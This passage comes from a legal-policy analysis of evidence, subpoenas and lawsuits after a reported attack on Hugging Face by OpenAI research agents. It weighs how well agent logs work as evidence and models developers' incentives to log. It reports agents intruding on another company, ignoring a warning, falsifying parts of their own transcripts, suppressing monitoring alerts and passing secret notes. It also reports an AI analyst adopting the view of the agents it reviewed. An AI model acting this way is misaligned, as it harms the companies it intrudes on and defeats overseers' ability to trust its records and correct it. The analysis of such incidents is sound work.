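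OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions and a period from June 26 to July 13. The questions left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's response and whether the incident was part of a pattern. A negligence suit would mostly concern these issues. The period excluded OpenAI's trouble with message boards in May and a later compromise of its own systems.

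The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they worked from transcripts that the company selected, at first only about 285. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and invited them back. They tested the larger set by taking 100 random messages from the message board and looking in the set for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the set contained a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true figure could easily be five or six points higher or lower, but this test is much better than taking a company's word that its production is complete.

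The transcripts had no times for individual actions, one of the gaps that would matter in court. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The order of events within one agent's run would be clear without times, but a claim that one agent acted on another's discovery might depend on these estimates.

Many agents' runs ended at about the same time, early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. An automatic limit would be an innocent explanation. A lawyer would ask whether an employee stopped the runs, because then someone at OpenAI might have known about the problem a week before the company says it detected anything. Nothing in either report suggests that an employee did.

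The investigators also couldn't run the research model that powered about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. An expert would need court-ordered, supervised access to change one instruction and see whether the agents still attacked, as Karvonen and colleagues did with other models.

OpenAI also had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. A private version, which went only to OpenAI, contained more than 100, so a plaintiff should ask for that version.

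METR also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its judgment calls about drafting and redactions. A cross-examiner would certainly quote that admission, but METR deserves credit for making it, and says it stands by its conclusions.

### Outsiders working from public traces

A fourth group, which included Jeffrey Ladish of the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, had no special access and worked from traces that the agents had left on public websites. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, dated September 25, reports behavior that earlier accounts had missed, including that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face. The group also published a redacted copy of its data.

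This kind of evidence is valuable because neither company decides what is in it, and anyone can check it. It can't show what happened inside OpenAI. It is also unlikely to exist in an ordinary case. For example, an agent that works only on a bookkeeping firm's laptop and a private server leaves no public record.

### Records that the agents had falsified

METR estimates that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, or at least 96 of them.

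In the bookkeeping case, people at the firm or the developer had the opportunity to alter the log. These findings suggest that the agent itself may have had it too. If so, entry 5 might record a click that Jones never made. A hash chain would not necessarily reveal this, because the entry could have been false from the start.

METR found only small and obvious tests in extremely long transcripts, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that 7% of the entries are false. But METR can't rule out subtler changes that it missed. A judge would probably still admit the transcripts, since authentication requires so little, and leave the jury to decide how far to trust them. An OpenAI engineer who certified that the logging system produces accurate results would have to explain the exceptions.

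The best answer to a challenge to an agent's logs is a second record that the agent couldn't reach. Hugging Face's platform logs are an obvious candidate for actions that affected the company, but the agents had gained extensive access there too, so an expert should ask whether they could also reach those logs. Actions entirely inside OpenAI may have no outside record for comparison.

According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Disabled monitoring can leave records missing, and the law on spoliation (the loss or destruction of evidence) fits this badly. A court can draw an adverse inference, presuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it, only if that party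 acted with intent. An agent's attempt to fool a grader does not show that its developer meant to cheat a litigant, so a court would be unlikely to draw the inference from what the agents did in July. But a developer that now knows its agents may interfere with records, and that expects to be sued, would struggle to argue that leaving those records where agents can access them is reasonable.

### AI agents as investigators

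The records were too long for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words that models process. A transcript of four million tokens contains about three million words, which would take a person roughly 200 hours to read. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 130 people a year of full-time work.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze its log in hours, a job it says would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. An injured business without such a model ready could take longer to find out what happened.

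The METR and Redwood team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though the same model ran about 5% of the attacking agents. That would be easy to challenge in court, because the model was judging the conduct of other copies of itself. METR raises this problem too, and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, the model failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific lie by the model but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

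The AI analysts also made ordinary errors. One missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The share of agents that had shown an interest in altering their records depended on the definition used. It was at least 20% under a strict definition and about 50% under some looser ones. The team spot-checked what it could, but the AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, and METR says it had to defer to them to a substantial extent.

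The findings still have some value despite these weaknesses. A quotation from a transcript is easy to verify, and a count of messages is fairly easy. A judgment about what hundreds of agents were trying to do is much harder to check. An expert who relied on one would have to show that the method behind it was reliable, as would anyone offering an AI-written summary in court.

The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The contractor's entire loss was also $400,000. Reading a seven-entry log requires no such analysis, but a plaintiff who had to search a developer's transcripts for similar incidents might well need a smaller version of it.

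### Subpoenas from the states

State attorneys general, unlike the contractor, can demand records before they sue. Fifteen states formed a coalition to demand transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI and METR both describe the main model as an internal one that OpenAI did not plan to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol was already public.

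Alabama issued its own subpoena in August under its law against deceptive trade practices. The attorney general's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* makes 16 requests. They cover all documents about the intrusion and the tests that led to it, everything about how OpenAI discovered it, the names of employees who had raised safety concerns about any model testing, and records of other unauthorized intrusions by OpenAI's models.

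The terms on preservation are strict:

- OpenAI must not destroy or lose any document that may be relevant, and must report any loss immediately.
- If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why.
- If OpenAI no longer has a document, it must describe the contents and say where the document is now.
- OpenAI must keep documents that it withholds as privileged, in their original format.

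The duty to explain each loss would have greatly helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, who could show that Tesla had received a file but not how it disappeared. It also suits agent records, because routine deletion and interference by an agent leave similar gaps, and only the developer can tell them apart. But the duty depends on the developer knowing what it has lost, and nobody can describe the contents of an entry that an agent prevented the software from writing.

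The subpoena's instructions on format suit agent records less well. They call for each document as page images, with a separate searchable text file. At 500 words a page, a transcript of three million words would become 6,000 images, which would be impractical to review. The text file would be usable, but it might not keep the links between each tool call and its result. The two sides should agree on another format, which the subpoena allows.

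The subpoena also asks for all materials relating to the "pre-release AI model" that OpenAI described in its blog post about the incident. This may not include the model's weights. Alabama would have been wise to name the weights in the preservation terms, because no expert can repeat the test without the weights.

California announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state's later complaint is mainly about OpenAI's conduct in testing its models, but also about what OpenAI sent in response.

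### The two lawsuits

LASST, a nonprofit legal advocacy group, sued OpenAI on September 29. Like the contractor, it has to get any transcripts through discovery. It may also have to show that the attack harmed it, or someone it represents, before the case can reach discovery.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces the suit, which claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights or safety. The suit also claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tests its models.

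The state doesn't have to prove that a particular agent caused a particular person's loss, because neither claim is for negligence or product liability. OpenAI's knowledge is likely to matter more. When a California appeals court upheld public nuisance liability against makers of lead paint in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), it relied on evidence that they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. Staff reactions to the alerts of May and June may therefore matter more in this case than anything the agents wrote.

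The complaint goes well beyond Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc, it alleges that:

- OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing;
- OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems;
- some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

California wants an injunction, the profits from the practices it describes, and a fine of $2,500 for each violation. Smalley (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also wants money returned to those who lost it, and that the fines would apply to each defendant separately. The fines would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, but they could be far larger if it counted a violation for every user who relied on a misleading statement.

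California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. By this account, the attorney general received far less than METR and Redwood, which saw more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted.

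OpenAI may have good reasons for the difference. The investigators worked on its premises and accepted its right to redact their report, while documents in a state's files are harder to control and could reveal security weaknesses. But given the investigators' access, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the transcripts were too difficult to collect. A judge could address the security concerns by ordering OpenAI to show the transcripts to the state's experts on similar terms.

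OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The company also says it commissioned the independent report. METR says it accepted no payment for the work apart from the free computing. OpenAI's published reply doesn't address the figure of 80 incidents.

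The table separates the state's allegations from what the published reconstructions support.

| California alleges | What the reconstructions support | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was foreseeable | OpenAI's report describes earlier escapes and alerts | Whether staff should have expected an attack on another company |
| OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | OpenAI says it switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do | Whether the remaining protections were reasonable |
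| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's report describes several earlier episodes, but nothing close to 80 | What counts as losing control, and how serious each case was |
| OpenAI misled the public about its testing | Very little, because agent logs don't record what executives knew | What OpenAI's leaders knew when the company made its promises |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | Nothing | What the subpoenas required and what OpenAI withheld |

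The parties are unlikely to dispute the basic facts of the attack, because OpenAI has published most of them. If section 1714.46, California's bar on blaming the AI, applies to a suit by the state, OpenAI also can't defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. The dispute will probably be about what people at OpenAI understood in May, June and early July. The state has asked for records of this and says it hasn't received them.

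No court appears to have ruled in either lawsuit by December 5, 2026. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer to the state was not due before mid-December.

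## Does the prospect of a lawsuit make developers log more or less?

OpenAI's records supplied much of the evidence about its agents' attack, including the earlier alerts that a plaintiff would quote against the company. Another developer could conclude that it should keep better records to explain itself, or fewer so that plaintiffs have less to quote.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a developer has to decide, before anything has gone wrong, whether to keep a full log of its agent's runs or no log at all. On cost alone, it keeps the log if

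pD + k < qD.

D is the damages at stake, p is the chance that a full log would show the developer was at fault, and q is the chance that the developer would lose without any log. The net cost of logging, k, is the cost of storage, security and legal review minus the log's value for other purposes. The model assumes that the developer loses if the log shows fault and wins if it doesn't.

D here is the contractor's $400,000. The other numbers are invented: k is $5,000, q is 0.3, and p is 0.1 for a careful developer and 0.5 for a careless one. In the last column, q rises to 0.8 under a rule that presumes fault when there is no log.

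| Developer | Expected cost with a full log | Without a log | Without a log, under the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (p = 0.1) | $45,000 | $120,000 | $320,000 |
| Careless (p = 0.5) | $205,000 | $120,000 | $320,000 |

The presumption leads both careful and careless developers to keep logs. Without it, only the careful ones do, so the logs most likely to help an injured person don't exist.

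The presumption also gives the careless developer more reason to improve its agent. Suppose it could cut p from 0.5 to 0.1 by making the agent safer. Without the presumption, it would then start logging, and its expected cost would fall from $120,000 to $45,000, a saving of $75,000. The presumption raises that saving to $160,000, because the expected cost would start at $205,000 and fall to the same $45,000.

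In the model, the lawsuit is certain, but a real developer pays for logging every year and may never be sued. A small developer with a 1% chance of such a lawsuit each year expects to pay $5,400 a year with a log and $1,200 without one, even if it is careful. The presumption raises the expected cost without a log only to $3,200. The risk of a lawsuit alone therefore doesn't justify logging for such a developer, and the decision depends on the log's other uses.

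Developers can also keep only part of a log. Suppose the careless developer records users' approvals and the actions that followed, but leaves out refusals and reasoning traces. The log would prove that Jones clicked "Approve" but not that the agent had searched for a login. If this partial log costs $2,000 and reduces the chance of losing to 0.2, the developer expects to pay $82,000, which is less than it would pay with a full log or with none. This is probably the most worrying result, because a self-serving log looks like good practice.

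### Does silence give a developer away?

An argument published by two economists in 1981 suggests that the careless developer shouldn't get away with this. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing about the number in a box but can't lie about it. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Sellers who understand this will disclose the true number, even when it is low.

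Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for "persuasion games," in which an interested party chooses which facts to give a decision-maker. If disclosure costs nothing and the decision-maker can tell when the party is withholding information, the decision-maker should assume the worst about whatever is missing, and the interested party should disclose everything. Milgrom suggested courtroom battles as one application.

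A jury that reasoned this way would treat a missing log as proof of fault, even though a developer that chose not to log doesn't know what the log would have recorded and made its choice before there was an accident to hide. Buyers in Grossman's example, by contrast, know that the seller has counted the apples.

A court may still be able to learn something from a missing log, because in the model only the careless developer goes without one. A court that understood this could infer that p is 0.5 and raise q to match. Going without a log would then cost the developer $200,000. The developer would pay more because of the inference, but it still wouldn't keep a full log, which would cost $205,000, including $5,000 for the logging itself.

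A developer with a damaging log may be able to pass for one that never kept any. Grubb (2011) analyzes this strategy in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* and finds that its success depends on how likely the audience thinks it is that the silent party has anything to disclose. Suppose 100 developers each face one lawsuit, and 30 were at fault. Sixty kept logs, including 18 of those at fault, and those 18 hide them. (This would break the rules of discovery, but it can be hard to prove.) In court, 58 developers now have no log, and 30 of them were at fault. A jury that knew these numbers should put the chance that a developer without a log was at fault at about 52%, which is far better for a developer at fault than producing the log.

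If 90 of the 100 had kept logs, only 37 would appear without one, and 30 of those (81%) would have been at fault. Failing to produce a log therefore suggests fault more strongly as logging becomes more common.

Real juries may be more forgiving than either figure suggests. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* tested the theory in laboratory experiments with a simple two-person game. Players with information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was less favorable. The other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A juror usually hears one case and never learns what a missing log would have shown, while an insurer that handles hundreds of claims has a much better chance of finding out.

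Rule 37(e) also requires proof of intent to deprive the other side of the evidence before a court or jury can infer that lost logs were unfavorable, and the rule doesn't cover records that nobody created. A lawyer can usually still point out the gap to the jury, but without a supporting instruction from the judge.

### Reasons to log that have little to do with court

Engineers need logs to find out why an agent failed, and security staff need them to detect an intruder. Business customers may want them for their own auditors. These benefits reduce k, which can be negative. With the invented numbers, the careless developer would keep a full log if its value to the company, after expenses, were more than the extra $80,000 it would cost the company in court.

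Engineers rarely need a transcript from last year, but an injured person may have several years to sue. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore probably affects how long a developer keeps its logs more than whether it logs at all.

A log can also be a company's best defense, especially in California, which bars companies from blaming the AI. In the model, the careful developer saves $75,000 by having a log.

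Insurers could also push developers to log more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers should require policyholders to log their agents' tool calls, inputs and outputs. Without such records, the person who assesses a claim has little more than "the policyholder's own narrative". In the paper's example, a policy excludes losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. To enforce the exclusion, the insurer has to show that the model was to blame and not the software built around it. This may mean running the same prompts on the model alone and checking whether standing instructions had put inappropriate pressure on it. Few claims would be large enough to justify that work, but the insurer needs the logs for those that are.

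Many of the report's contributors work for insurers, brokers or a company that underwrites AI risks, so they stand to gain from a larger market. Their reasoning about claims still seems sound, because an insurer needs to know what happened to decide whether it owes anything.

Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers' demands may explain some of the difference, but companies that buy insurance may also be more careful to begin with.

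An insurer has this influence only if it covers the risk, because an insurer that won't pay for an agent's mistakes has no reason to ask how the agent keeps its log. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. Other insurers may keep the cover and charge more for it. The insurance broker Lockton has warned that transactions by autonomous agents could change how insurers assess and price risk, according to Snape (2026) in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*.

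### Reasons to keep less

The obvious reason to log less is that plaintiffs can obtain logs in discovery. If the developer never kept a transcript, plaintiffs can't quote it and lawyers don't have to review it. Plaintiffs can also use old logs to show what the company should have known. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer with safety logs has a duty to act on them, and compares a developer who doesn't to the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, who had no working radio. It says the developer's position is arguably weaker, because the developer ignores a warning it already has, while the tug owner had no means of hearing one.

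Holding developers responsible for what is in their logs seems fair to the people harmed, but on its own it would make unread logs a liability and reward developers for deleting them. A court that takes this approach should also be willing to ask whether a careful developer would have kept logs. *The T.J. Hooper* supports asking that question, since the owner lost for failing to get a radio.

Privacy is a better reason to limit logging. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that more logging is not always desirable, because detailed records can expose users' data, employees' activity and confidential systems. It recommends keeping records for a stated purpose and a justified period, and giving access to people who need to question what an agent did. Access matters for someone like the contractor, who has no account with the developer and may not know where to send a complaint.

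Developers also worry about trade secrets. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls for the release of logs from agent tests. It predicts that many developers will object over trade secrets, privacy and contamination, which happens when test material gets into the data used to train later models. It suggests redacting logs and controlling access to them. These concerns are a better reason to limit who sees a log than to avoid keeping one.

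The cost of storage is probably the weakest reason to log less. Even a transcript of four million tokens takes up about 16 megabytes as plain text, roughly the size of a few photographs. Protecting and searching hundreds of millions of such transcripts costs much more than storing them.

### What companies actually do

The model predicts that companies with something to fear from lawsuits will keep less log data, but there is too little evidence on agents to test this. The big providers have short default retention periods, and Ezell and colleagues noted such limits in 2025. Fear of lawsuits could explain these policies, but so could customers' demand for privacy. Anthropic's longer retention for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models suggests that other concerns can override a preference for keeping nothing.

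The way agents store their logs suggests that many developers haven't thought about lawsuits at all. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file with weaker protection than an ordinary operating system gives its logs, and a malicious tool can overwrite the file. A developer that planned to rely on its log at trial would want better protection, and so would one that feared the log but wanted to avoid accusations of tampering.

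Carmakers look like a counterexample to the pessimistic prediction. Almost all of them install event data recorders, even though no US rule requires it and plaintiffs can use the data. They had engineering reasons, but they may also have expected the data to help them (a low p in the model), because much of it is about the driver. There is little direct evidence of how much litigation influenced the decision. An agent's log is also riskier for its developer, because it mostly records what the product did.

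The best evidence of how legal risk changes record-keeping comes from data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks, including 23 lawyers. Companies usually hire a specialist firm to investigate a breach. None of the lawyers always encouraged that firm to write a final report, and about half normally told it not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

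Many of the lawyers mentioned two court rulings, the first in 2020, that had made such reports harder to keep confidential. One estimated that they had commissioned written reports about 75% of the time before the first ruling and now went without one at least 75% of the time. This is a single lawyer's estimate, but it describes a change in documentation that followed a change in the law, which is rare in this field.

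The lawyers' choices also fit the model quite well. They were more willing to ask for a report when the company had strong security and was attacked anyway. Several were unlikely to want one when the company had been careless or expected a lawsuit, so the worst incidents were the least likely to have a written explanation.

By contrast, most of the people interviewed thought that fear of creating evidence would rarely stop companies from doing security work before a breach, because the benefit of preventing an attack was too large. Some lawyers did tone down alarming security assessments. Lawyers also treated the collection of computer logs as routine work that they didn't need to supervise closely. If AI companies behave similarly, most of their agents' logs will survive, but the written analysis that explains them will disappear.

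Insurers both encourage and discourage documentation. Many cyber policies give customers an emergency number that connects them directly to a law firm, and the lawyers who got most of their work from insurers were the most likely to avoid a written report. An AI insurer could similarly require detailed logs when it sells a policy, then recommend a lawyer who discourages anyone from writing about them.

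The legal uncertainty has continued since 2023. *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, says that good security practice is to hire an investigator who already knows the company's systems, but that a court may then treat the investigator's work as ordinary business and refuse to keep it confidential.

One episode from the Hugging Face attack resembles this pattern. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, OpenAI first explained the background to the attack on stage at a security conference in August, without a written report. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had asked for redacted copies of the agents' traces and wondered why leading developers didn't routinely analyze their agents' logs. But the conference had invited OpenAI to speak, and the company later published a technical report,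 so the talk is weak evidence that OpenAI was avoiding a written record.

### Candor and litigation

VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." Product liability often depends on what a company knew or could have foreseen, and AI companies have published more warnings about their own products than almost any other industry. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to push for less openness, and call that the rational legal move.

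They also report the opposite view, that frequent warnings and efforts to protect users could help AI companies in court. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Jorge Monroy of Verdict Insight Partners similarly advises companies that use agents to document their risk controls, because jurors may see an agent's unexpected behavior as foreseeable and as a sign of poor safeguards. If jurors are going to think the harm was foreseeable anyway, a record of precautions might protect the company better than having no record.

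Both sides are right about different records, because a candid record is dangerous mainly for a developer that doesn't follow up on it. Suppose an engineer at the developer writes, "After a refusal, the agent sometimes looks for other logins." The message helps the developer show reasonable care if the next record is a fix and a test showing that the fix mostly worked. If the developer did nothing for six months, the message is strong evidence for the contractor.

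But a company can't follow up on everything. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about investigators who offer nine ideas for preventing another attack. The lawyer doesn't want the ideas in the report because the client might adopt only three, and a later attack might exploit a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed. A jury would then judge the company's choice knowing which idea had turned out to matter, which the company couldn't have known when it chose. Many lawyers would rather not have the list, even though a short note explaining why the company put off the other six would help.

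Avoiding written reports also harms safety. The investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that without a written report, a company can't easily check its progress later and its technical staff find it harder to persuade managers to pay for improvements. Trout and colleagues make the same complaint about liability and urge governments to change liability and discovery rules that encourage companies to hide or destroy incident data.

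### Requiring minimum contents

The most direct remedy is a law that specifies what an agent's log must contain. Developers could start from a security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026). It comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. Under the standard, when an agent takes a security-critical action on its own initiative, the log should record the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome of the decision. Entry 5 in the bookkeeping log would fall short because it doesn't record what Jones approved. The EU's AI Act has no comparable list for most systems.

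If the law required developers to log a short list of items, large developers could comply fairly cheaply, but the burden on small ones would be heavier. Any list would need regular revision as agents change. The loss of privacy would depend mostly on whether the law required full text or only a few fields.

In the model, the careless developer saves $85,000 by having no log instead of a full one, so a $50,000 fine would not deter it. If regulators caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to exceed $170,000.

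The easiest way for a developer to evade the rule is to keep a log that complies but is of little use as evidence. The developer could fill in the details field with "user approved action", or delete the log after a day if the law didn't set a retention period. It could also let the agent act through a tool that doesn't write to the log. A regulator would have to test the log by giving the agent known tasks and checking what was recorded.

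### Presuming fault when the log is missing

A legal presumption against developers who lack logs would let them decide what to record but weaken their defense if they recorded nothing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has a version of this presumption, which applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes going further than US or EU law generally does now, by requiring whoever controls the logging to preserve tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. Missing or selectively designed logs would count as evidence of a defective design, and could justify an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof.

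The main drawback of the presumption is that it would hurt honest developers. A developer that lost its log in a fire, or promised a hospital not to keep any data, would look as guilty as one that had something to hide. Developers might respond by keeping everything for years, which would be bad for the privacy of people who will never be in a lawsuit. Letting defendants rebut the presumption would reduce the harm to honest developers but not the harm to privacy.

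A presumption also wouldn't give the worst developers a reason to keep a log. With q at 0.8, the model's cutoff for p is about 0.79, so a developer almost certain that its log would show fault would still do better without a log.

If the presumption applied only when no log existed, the careless developer could avoid it with the self-serving log, which would still cost it only $82,000. *Acting with AI* tries to prevent this by applying the presumption to selective logs too. But every log leaves something out, so a court would need a way to decide which omissions were suspicious. A list of minimum contents would provide one. The two remedies would therefore work much better together, with the presumption applying whenever a required field was missing.

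### Giving the log to a neutral party

In another approach, the agent's software would send a copy of each log entry to an outside custodian as it wrote the entry. The custodian would release the copy only to someone with the right to see it, such as a party with a court order. The developer couldn't delete that copy after an accident, and neither could an agent trying to hide what it had done. The contractor would have a single place to send a preservation letter.

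No AI developer appears to have adopted such a system for lawsuits. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* describes the closest proposal. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the most serious ones. The researchers would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done. But METR is asking for access after an incident, so the company would still hold the records until then.

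Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers and cloud companies could be a cheaper source of outside records. These companies already see much of what a customer's agent does, including which tools it calls and whether human approval steps are working, and could share some of this with insurers. These records could help in a claim against the bookkeeping firm. They would be less useful in a claim against the model's provider, which would be supplying evidence about itself, and three providers account for more than 80% of deployments.

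A custodian that kept full copies of the logs would hold the invoices, passwords and messages of thousands of businesses, which would make it an obvious target for hackers. Encrypting the copies would help, but someone would have to keep the keys. Storing only hashes would cost very little, but they would be useless if the developer had deleted the text. A sensible compromise would be for developers to send the custodian only the logs of runs that involve a mass deletion or a large payment.

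Developers could evade the system by leaving entries out of the copy they send, because a custodian can protect only what it receives. If developers chose and paid their own custodian, they might also prefer one that asked few questions. And if the system were voluntary, only careful developers would join.

### Aviation's split between records and reports

US aviation law protects some records of a crash from lawsuits so that investigators can learn from them. Under section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a party to a lawsuit generally can't use discovery to get a cockpit voice or video recording. A judge can make an exception only after reviewing the recording in private and deciding that the party needs it for a fair trial. The judge must then limit the recording's use to that case and keep it under seal if it becomes evidence.

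*49 USC 1114* bars the NTSB from publishing the recording but requires it to release the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, so the public still learns much of what the crew said.

The NTSB's reports have even stronger protection. No part of a report may be used in a lawsuit for damages over the accident it describes. In its regulations, the NTSB interprets this ban as covering the Board's conclusions about the cause, so lawyers can still use its investigators' factual reports.

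| Aviation record | Rule in a damages lawsuit | Closest record for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data, such as speed and altitude | Section 1154 doesn't restrict it | Tool calls, results and approvals |
| Cockpit voice or video recording | Only if a judge finds it necessary for a fair trial | Staff messages while they responded to the incident |
| NTSB's conclusions about the cause | Barred | An independent investigator's conclusions |

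Like a cockpit recording, a reasoning trace can reveal what led up to a mistake. The law protects cockpit recordings largely because pilots have a right to privacy and a reason to speak freely, and a model has no comparable claim to protection. Entry 3 should probably be as available to the contractor as the rest of the log, with any private information about users removed where it isn't relevant.

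Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar split for cyberattacks. They would let a company keep confidential the material it produces while responding to an attack, whether or not a lawyer was involved. In return, the company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. For agents, this would let a developer's engineers write frankly about what went wrong, while the contractor got the log. It deals with the written analysis, which the interviews suggest companies are most likely to suppress.

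Such a rule would make it harder for injured people to prove their claims. It might keep a jury from seeing statements like OpenAI's admission that earlier signs "could have triggered an earlier response." A contractor with $400,000 at stake would then have to pay an expert to reach a conclusion that the developer's own engineers had already written down.

This protection works in aviation partly because investigators don't have to rely on the airline's honesty. Regulations require airliners to carry recorders and specify what the recorders must capture, and the NTSB takes charge of the recorders after a crash. An AI developer chooses what to log, keeps the log and often investigates itself. If the law protected the developer's analysis without first requiring a good log, the developer could leave damaging facts out of the log and put them only in the analysis.

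Some companies have already tried something like this under existing law. Debevoise cites a 2017 case over a data breach at the health insurer Premera. After Premera hired outside lawyers, the security firm Mandiant kept doing the same work, except that it now reported to the lawyers and labeled its communications "privileged". The court wasn't persuaded that the label made ordinary work confidential. A judge applying an aviation-style rule to AI would have to look just as closely at when and why each document was written.
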